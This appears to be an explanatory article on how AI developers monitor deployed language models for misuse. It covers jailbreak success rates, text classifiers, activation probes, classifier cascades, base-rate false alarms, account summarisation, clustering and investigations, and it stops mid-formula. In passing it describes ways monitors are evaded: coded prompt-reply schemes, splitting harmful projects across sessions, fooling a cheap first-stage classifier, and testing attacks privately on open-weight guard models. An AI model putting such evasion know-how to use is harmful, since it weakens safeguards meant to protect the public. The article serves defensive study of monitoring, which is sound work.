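# Monitoring AI models for misuse, and what interpretability adds

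## What is misuse monitoring, and what can a monitor look at?

Misuse monitoring means watching how people use a deployed AI model to catch those who want its help in doing harm. The models are large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in and produce text and increasingly run code and operate other software. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, monitor for attempts to get help with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with more everyday abuses such as fraud and spam. A *misuse monitor* is any system that watches a model's use for harmful requests or users and triggers a response. The model it watches is the *guarded model*.

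### Misuse, and the limits of refusal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published safety strategy, defines misuse by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example a hacker who gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the system itself takes harmful actions that it "knows", in a very broad sense, the developer did not intend. The paper proposes to defend against misalignment by treating the model as an untrusted insider, whereas in misuse the model is more like a powerful tool and the user is the suspect.

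Misuse and misalignment can overlap. The same authors point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person. Some safeguards also address both problems. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its model GPT-6 Astra describes protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

Defining misuse by intent is a problem for monitoring because no monitor can observe intent. A burglar and a locksmith can send the same request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes computer security as an especially hard domain because harmful prompts closely resemble the requests that defenders make every day. Requests and skills that serve both harmful and legitimate ends are usually called *dual use*.

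Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they also need monitors because people keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an early overview for the research organisation GovAI, Clifford writes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. GPT-4 is now several model generations old, but later models have been jailbroken too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in the company's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model that had only its built-in safety training, and 4.4% of the time once Anthropic added a first generation of monitors.

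Better training may not close the gap. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers over a decade on resistance to manipulated inputs, yet anyone with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily. They add that with text, it is unclear how to check that the problem has been solved, because inputs that break a model are so hard to search for.

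With a monitor in place, an attacker must both get a harmful answer from the guarded model and keep the monitor from flagging the exchange, and a trick that achieves one may undermine the other. Developers can also retrain the monitor or make it stricter without changing the guarded model. In addition, a monitor can keep a record of a user's attempts, whereas a refusal alone leaves the user free to rephrase and try again.

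Attackers can still jailbreak monitors. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A company also cannot monitor a model that people download and run on their own machines. Clifford notes that these users can often disable such safeguards by changing a few lines of code.

### Following one request

Suppose the administrator of a small office network asks a model for a script that lists which computers run outdated software. This is an ordinary request, but an intruder might make it too.

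A monitor can first look at the account, which exists before the administrator types anything. Shah and colleagues' list of possible inputs includes the user's past interactions with the company's models, other users' past interactions, and background information about the person, such as the result of an identity check. How much of this the company has depends on how the request arrives. Many requests come through an API, which other businesses use to build a model into their own products, and the provider may then see only the business and not the person using the product. Anthropic lets these customers choose whether to pass on an identifier for each end user, and asks them to scramble any they do pass on, to protect privacy. Anthropic can use the identifiers to pinpoint violations more precisely.

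A monitor can also look at the prompt, which usually contains much more than the typed question. It can include earlier messages, attached files, search results and notes saved from previous conversations. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, says that the company's checks cover all of this material, so a block can result from something the user never wrote. If our administrator pastes in a web page about an attack, the checks cover that page too.

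The guarded model now processes the prompt, producing many intermediate numbers that the user never sees. These numbers are called activations and are explained below.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of a harmful task. It is less certain how useful this check remains. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

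A monitor can check a reply while the model is still generating it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's newer monitors, describes one that scores the reply in small batches, so the system can stop an answer partway through. A company can instead hold back the whole reply until a check is complete, but this delays the response.

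Analysts and programs can also review a stored conversation hours or weeks later and compare it with everything else the account has done. Some misuse shows up only at this stage. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of automated influence operations, in which each message may look innocent and only the messages taken together reveal the operation.

### Tokens, layers and activations

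Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer is a set of calculations that updates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. After some layers, the list for the word "bank" can also reflect that the earlier text is about rivers.

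After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished.

*Activations* are the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, one list for each token at each layer. For one estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, or about 188,000 numbers per token and some 190 million for a conversation of a thousand tokens. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, and the system normally discards them after use.

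Activations are useful for monitoring because they carry information about what the text means in a form that a program can read. A small classifier trained on the activations, or *probe*, can learn which patterns of numbers tend to accompany harmful requests. Anthropic compares these patterns to the model's "gut intuitions", though a probe needs only a reliable statistical link between the numbers and the harm.

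Monitors fall into two main kinds, depending on what they look at. A *black-box* monitor reads only text: the prompt, the reply, and the written reasoning if it has access to that. It is typically a second language model that judges the conversation. A *white-box* monitor uses the guarded model's activations. Anyone who can see the conversation can build a black-box monitor, including a business that rents the model. Building a white-box monitor requires access to the model's inner computations, which in practice only the company running the model has.

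White-box monitoring has moved from research into products. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini models. OpenAI says in its September 2026 account of the preparations for Astra that it added activation-based classifiers with the earlier model GPT-5.6. These deployments don't establish whether activations contain anything that a good reader of the text would miss. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of such monitors for AI agents, cautions that even when internal access improves a monitor's predictions, this does not show that the monitor has found a privileged or causal state inside the model.

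### Thresholds and errors

Most monitors produce a score, say between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, called the *threshold*, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Raising a given monitor's threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, so a claim that a monitor catches 95% of attacks means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example of a false positive in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards switched to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?"

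The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Companies like to report it because they can measure it without knowing which users meant harm. They cannot measure the miss rate that way, because the harmful exchanges that the monitor missed look like any other unflagged exchanges in the logs.

People easily confuse the flag rate, which is the share of all queries flagged, with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless queries flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found a flag rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's public summary presents the same number as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Confusing the two matters little when nearly all traffic is harmless, because the rates are then almost equal, but it would be a serious mistake on a test set where half the examples are attacks.

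### Why most flags are wrong

Even a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% can produce mostly false alarms when harmful exchanges are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would flag 9 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
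|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,990 | 9,999,990 |
| All | about 5,009 | about 9,994,991 | 10,000,000 |

Of roughly 5,009 flags, 9 are right. That is about 0.2%, or one in 560.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of traffic that is harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

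With *p* at one in a million, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A perfect catch rate would add only one correct flag to the 9. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, more than 500 times lower than in the example.

Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a hypothetical small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which are traces of break-ins. Even if a detector caught every trace, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems, rather than the detection rate, and he expected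 that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful instead of 10, about 15% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. So a flag for a common abuse such as spam may be some evidence of misuse, while a flag for bioweapons work, which we hope is extremely rare, is very little evidence until someone investigates further.

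This also makes a single flag poor grounds for punishing anyone. If a harmless user has 1,000 exchanges in a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one flag is about 39%. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%, which is a reason to look at accounts over time. But in practice, flags are not independent, since a toxicologist may trigger the same monitor every working day for legitimate reasons.

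*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for older security systems, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring them all makes the system useless.

### What happens after a flag

The solution is to match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. The system can block the request or stop the reply midway. It can instead add instructions that steer the guarded model towards a safer answer, or hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes for biology questions. A user with an innocent purpose then still gets an answer. The system can also let the exchange proceed and log it for later, which requires the company to keep the data. Users of Fable 5 had to accept 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from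 the education company DeepLearning.AI. Human reviewers can then examine the case, and the company can warn the user, limit the account or ban it. Anthropic bases these account-level measures on patterns of violations it has investigated, and terminates accounts only in severe cases.

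## How do classifiers that read the conversation detect misuse?

The usual black-box monitor is a *text classifier*, a second model that reads only the conversation. Developers usually make one by *fine-tuning* an existing language model, which means training it further on examples of a single task, in this case conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

Classifiers for the worst harms have very few real examples to train on, and a company can't safely wait for more people to seek help with a nerve agent before training one. The training data also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, because if chemistry appears only in harmful conversations, the classifier will flag chemistry homework.

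Anthropic's solution was to have language models write the training examples. It published the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025). Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers in that paper but still produces training data in much the same way.

### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues say the allowed list is essential for limiting refusals of innocent requests.

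A language model then writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model for this, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of the harmful material. A second model filtered out any remaining refusals.

Programs then translate the examples into other languages, paraphrase them, vary the standing instructions that come before the user's message, wrap them in known styles of jailbreak, and combine these changes. The meaning stays the same, so each new version can keep the original label. Without this step, a classifier might learn little more than the habitual phrasing of the model that wrote the examples. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of transformation generally let the classifiers catch more attacks at the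 same false positive rate. More training data and larger classifiers also helped.

The researchers got further examples from automated *red-teaming*, which means testing a safeguard by trying to defeat it. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak methods, and it wrote new attacks based on them. They also added a large pool of ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

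When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and run the process again, which is much faster than collecting and labelling new conversations by hand. But the classifier trains on a language model's imitation of misuse, and real users may write differently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve even their newer classifiers.

### One classifier for the prompt, another for the reply

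The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier assessed the prompt as a whole. The output classifier scored the reply after every token as the model wrote it, estimating from the text so far whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the score rose above a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

Each training example has only one label, *y*, for the whole reply: 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless. Let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the whole reply is harmful. Training minimises

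loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ [ −*y* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ) ]

The sum is large when the estimates are far from the label, and largest when they are confident and wrong. The first term measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, as an ordinary language model does. This term discourages the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly, and λ sets the term's weight.

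There is a mismatch between judging each token separately and the way the system works in use. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and three successive estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The system stops the reply at the second token, so the reassuring third estimate comes too late. What matters in practice is the highest estimate so far. Training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, however, because only one token in each reply then affects how the classifier changes. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other. If *s*ₜ is the raw estimate at token *t*, they used

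*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × (highest of *s*₁ to *s*ₜ)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A correct score can't stop misuse unless the rest of the system acts on it in time. During testing, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report from the testers, which at first looked like a complete defeat of the classifiers, depended on this error.

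To see what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further, to 0.5%. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts, although the version they tested was an early prototype, far too strict for ordinary use.

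### What the first system cost

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A monitor that strict is useless as a product, even if it is very hard to defeat. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They set the two thresholds by searching for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on sets of harmless requests below fixed limits.

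The figures usually quoted for the improved system are a 23.7% increase in the computation needed to run the guarded model and refusal of an additional 0.38% of production traffic. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, about 19 of which were extra refusals, so a different sample could easily have given a somewhat different rate. It also applies only to classifiers that covered chemical weapons. With the same method and a broader list covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

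For a large service with a hypothetical 10 million conversations a day, even 0.38% would mean 38,000 additional refusals daily. The computing cost is also hard to accept, because the company has to screen every harmless conversation about recipes or holiday plans to catch a handful of dangerous requests.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

An output classifier that reads only the reply cannot tell whether "Yes, double it" is advice about a cake or a dose of poison. Judging the prompt and the reply separately fails whenever the prompt gives innocent-looking words in the reply a harmful meaning, because neither text looks harmful on its own. Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up coded communication, but later testers still found ways around it.

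Such disguises tend to make the model's answers worse, because it must follow a complicated scheme while answering. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions under two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers took the gap between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

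In January 2026 they published their remedy, the *exchange classifier*, a text classifier that judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it reads the reply in small batches of tokens, each time with the prompt and the earlier part of the reply in view. The system stores the results of its earlier calculations, so the classifier does not have to reread everything for each batch.

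This required no special training. The researchers let their standard input classifier continue reading into the reply. Testers found roughly half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the two-classifier system, although the comparison rests on few discoveries. The improvement from such a simple change suggests that the earlier classifiers were limited more by missing context than by their ability to recognize misuse.

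The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair. In that pair, a fairly small model read the prompt and an even smaller one read the reply. The exchange classifier used the larger model to read both, and replies can be long.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Nearly all conversations are plainly harmless, so reading every one carefully wastes compute. A *cascade* checks every conversation with a monitor that needs little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built from text classifiers alone, the first stage took about a third as much compute to run as the second.

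A flag from the first stage sends the exchange to the second stage instead of triggering a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. The whole system refused 0.036% of production traffic, so the second stage cleared roughly 280 exchanges for each one it refused.

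If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and *e* is the share that goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute each time it runs, the total is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 units, or 77% of the total, which is the share the paper reports.

The total saving is harder to reproduce. Running the second stage on everything takes 2.3 times as much compute as a cascade that uses 0.43 units. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the original exchange classifier used 3 times as much compute as their new second stage alone, because the new stage uses newer models and more efficient software. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 6.9 times, but the paper reports 5.4. The inputs are approximate, and small changes to them would close the gap.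 If the first stage used 43% as much compute as the second and passed on 13% of traffic, the saving would be 5.4 times and the first stage would still account for 77% of the cascade's compute.

| System | Computation (two-classifier system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Text-only cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |

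The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. The two-classifier system refused 0.073% of production traffic, far below the 0.38% from 2025, because the researchers had rebuilt it for the test with different rules and thresholds. Most of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to the newer figures therefore came before the exchange classifier. The units also differ, because the 2025 figure is an increase measured over conversations, while the 2026 figures are shares of individual queries.

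According to the formula, halving the share of traffic that goes to the second stage would cut total compute by only about 12%, whereas halving the first stage's compute would cut the total by 38%. This is why Anthropic's next design replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute.

In a cascade, the second, more accurate classifier checks only what the first one flags, so an attacker who learns to fool the first doesn't have to fool the second. In a hypothetical example, if the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

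### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI also runs a classifier that needs little compute before one that needs more, but its first stage sorts conversations by subject. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 description of that stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content "is related to biology". Only conversations about biology went on to a closer check.

OpenAI has since extended the design to other subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that family of models in July, describes a single two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for the newer model. The first tier scans messages in all conversations, using both text classifiers and classifiers that use activations. If any of them flags something, the content goes to the second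 tier, where a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner determines which category in a detailed list of threats the reply belongs to, if any. The system blocks replies in the high-risk categories.

Sorting by topic makes the first tier's job simpler. An attacker who claims to be preparing a safety course may mislead a classifier about the purpose of a request, but a request about biology still goes to the second tier unless the attacker hides its subject. Ordinary biology homework goes to the second tier too. This problem is probably worse in computer security, because so much everyday programming touches on it. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead, which should let it pass over most homework but requires the cheaper model to make finer distinctions.

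OpenAI has published results for the complete two-tier system on GPT-5.6. Its test set mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic examples, and biology and cybersecurity experts helped validate it. The monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the monitor could catch a larger share of typical misuse. OpenAI didn't give a false positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how much legitimate work the monitor would have blocked at the same settings.

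In cybersecurity, the monitor caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the reply, and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts cases caught at either point, checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to checking the reply. Two independent checks with those catch rates would together have caught about 95%, so the two checks seem to miss largely the same cases.

OpenAI uses this monitor to block some dual-use help that the guarded model's own training might allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. The company can then offer different settings to vetted biologists and security researchers without training a separate model for them.

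### Learning a policy from examples, or reading it

There are two main ways to specify what a classifier should count as misuse. The traditional way is to label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier on them. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what examples with the same label have in common. If the policy changes, the developer must relabel the data and retrain the classifier.

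A classifier can also take the written policy as an input each time it runs. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, work this way. They take a policy and the content to check, then write out some reasoning and give a verdict. A gaming forum could supply a rule against posts about cheating, and a shopping site one against fake reviews. If a rule is badly worded, staff can rewrite it and see the effect at once. They can also read the model's reasoning to find out which clause led to a mistake.

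A model still has to be trained to apply a written policy. OpenAI developed the approach for its internal safety reasoner, which it trained to label content under written policies. During training, the model received a reward when its judgement matched that of human experts. It practised applying rules in general rather than memorising one set, so it can also work with a new policy.

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Both are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. They handle only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), and users can set how much the models reason before answering. Meta's Llama Guard, an older family of open-weight models that first appeared in 2023, falls between the two approaches. Meta trained it on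 a set list of hazard categories, but the list also appears in the prompt, where users can change it.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on one of OpenAI's internal tests, while the much bigger GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The test was strict. The models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%. The result shows that a smaller specialised model can match a large general one at this task, but we can infer little from it about how often either would miss a dangerous request.

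Flexibility reduces accuracy and increases computation. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks. Earlier in 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of a larger model prompted with instructions, one of which also saw 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and needed the least computation. But the prompted model had no special training in applying policies, so the comparison may understate what a model like gpt-oss-safeguard can do.

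The reasoning also takes time, because the model writes text before reaching a verdict. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. It limits this computation by using small trained classifiers to choose what the safety reasoner reads. To limit the delay, it sometimes lets the reasoner work while the reply is being sent to the user. The system can still intervene, but the user may have seen part of the answer.

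OpenAI's monitor uses trained classifiers to identify the broad topic, a question that stays stable, and a written policy to make the finer decision. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns how people use the model. Editing the policy is faster than retraining a classifier. Anthropic's constitution is also a written policy that staff can edit, but the edits take effect only after staff generate new examples and train the classifier on them.

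Open-weight guard models let businesses monitor conversations this way even if they cannot train their own classifiers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can run gpt-oss-safeguard on its users' conversations, using its own rules and without sending the text to another provider. But attackers can download the same model and test attacks on it in private, where nobody can count their failed attempts or ban their accounts.

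## How is misuse found when no single conversation gives it away?

The classifiers described so far judge one exchange at a time, but some harmful projects contain hardly any exchanges that deserve a flag. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements to defraud advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases. The two cases differ in the number of clicks and in what else the user does.

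Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from real accounts between December 2025 and August 2026. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude draft requests for quotes, prepare tender documents and look up suppliers, which is ordinary office work. The purpose appeared elsewhere in the account, in briefings telling the manager's director how the purchases would get around European trade controls. In another case, an app studio had Claude play thousands of invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. The instructions to the model read like those of a normal role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

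Other users deliberately split a project into smaller tasks. According to the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the developer split up the work.

Finding such cases usually takes *offline monitoring*, the later review of stored conversations and accounts. It comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it lets analysts link accounts that share infrastructure and spend far more time and computation on a suspicious case. It can't cover customers with a zero data retention contract, because the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies.

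### Summarising everything an account has done

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The company expected some spam and fraud but could not list every kind of misuse in advance, and a trained classifier mostly finds the kinds of harm in its training data. Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built a monitor using a method they call *hierarchical summarisation*.

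A language model first summarises each interaction separately, reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots, to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user seemed to want, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used.

A model can then consider many interactions together. Suppose an account has 200 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. The full record of 20 million tokens is too long to read at once, but 200 summaries of 300 tokens each come to 60,000. The model uses these summaries to write a report on the whole account. The report breaks down the different uses, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns the account a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews it.

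The reviewer starts with this report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample is a useful check because the model may have cited the interactions that best fit its conclusion.

The model's instructions describe known harms, but it must also flag anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm nobody had thought to list.

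Staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the user was doing harm. These figures apply only to summaries of single interactions. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole accounts highly reliable but give no figures for them, and note that these reports are harder to assess because they contain more inference. An attacker could also write text to mislead the summariser, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret.

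The early results that Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025 were reassuring, because the worst behaviour they had found, apart from that of known testers, was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Grouping conversations across accounts

Reports on individual accounts can miss an operation that spreads its work thinly over hundreds of them. Another Anthropic system, Clio, looks for similar conversations across accounts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*.

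A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as the task that the user wanted done. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters, with a standard method called *k*-means. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and μ is the centre of the cluster it belongs to, the method tries to minimise

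Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖²

which is the total squared distance between the conversations and their cluster centres. It starts with *k* rough centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the clusters settle.

A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary for each. Since there can be thousands of clusters, Clio groups them under broader headings, and analysts browse them on a map. They can colour the map by, for example, the share of conversations in which Claude refused to help.

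Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. To test its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, since many cover several topics at once.

Clio found coordinated abuse that checking each conversation separately would have missed. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that someone was running the accounts together to produce spam, and removed the accounts. In another cluster, the accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also caught some operations whose wording varied enough to get past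 a search for repeated text.

Analysts can also use Clio to find mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison assumes the model's scores are correct, so it cannot reveal kinds of misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss.

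Clio is much less useful for rare events. *K*-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so a lone request for help with a weapon may end up among hundreds of harmless chemistry questions, and the cluster's summary is unlikely to mention it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They also do not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster, because innocent users may be in it too.

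### Privacy, and when Anthropic relaxes it

Anthropic built Clio partly to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. It has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation leaves out private details, and so does the model that summarises each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A final model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from Clio's output, which challenges this kind of assurance.

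For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The minimum size would hide a small ring of abusers. Only a few authorised employees can see the results, but the privacy findings from ordinary runs don't apply to these investigations.

### From a lead to a ban

The Anthropic team that investigates serious misuse gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information, according to its web page, *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

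Outside tips can supply context that the conversations lack. Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking user who was producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of it looked like the work of a regular local journalist. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project's reporting also helped confirm who was involved. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya generating political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. The user was also marketing retail brands with the same template.

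The report gives less detail about how Anthropic found a group developing weapons in northern Yemen, saying only that it did so through internal investigations. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missile designs. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, in place of human engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Individual tasks such as flight simulation are also part of civilian drone projects, and the group divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose.

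Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. But by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Investigators often can't establish intent even when they can see the whole account. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims, for a national research programme. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. One instruction to Claude stood out, which was to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned the researcher for using Claude from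 an unsupported region, which it could establish without proving a harmful purpose.

### Does a provider have to catch every attempt?

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, argues that a provider can still catch misuse spread over many questions. The essay assumes that a small group of non-experts would need hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, roughly equivalent to many hours of expert advice. Each question gives the provider another chance to catch the group, and catching them once is enough if the provider then bans them and reports them to the police.

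If the monitor catches each question with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

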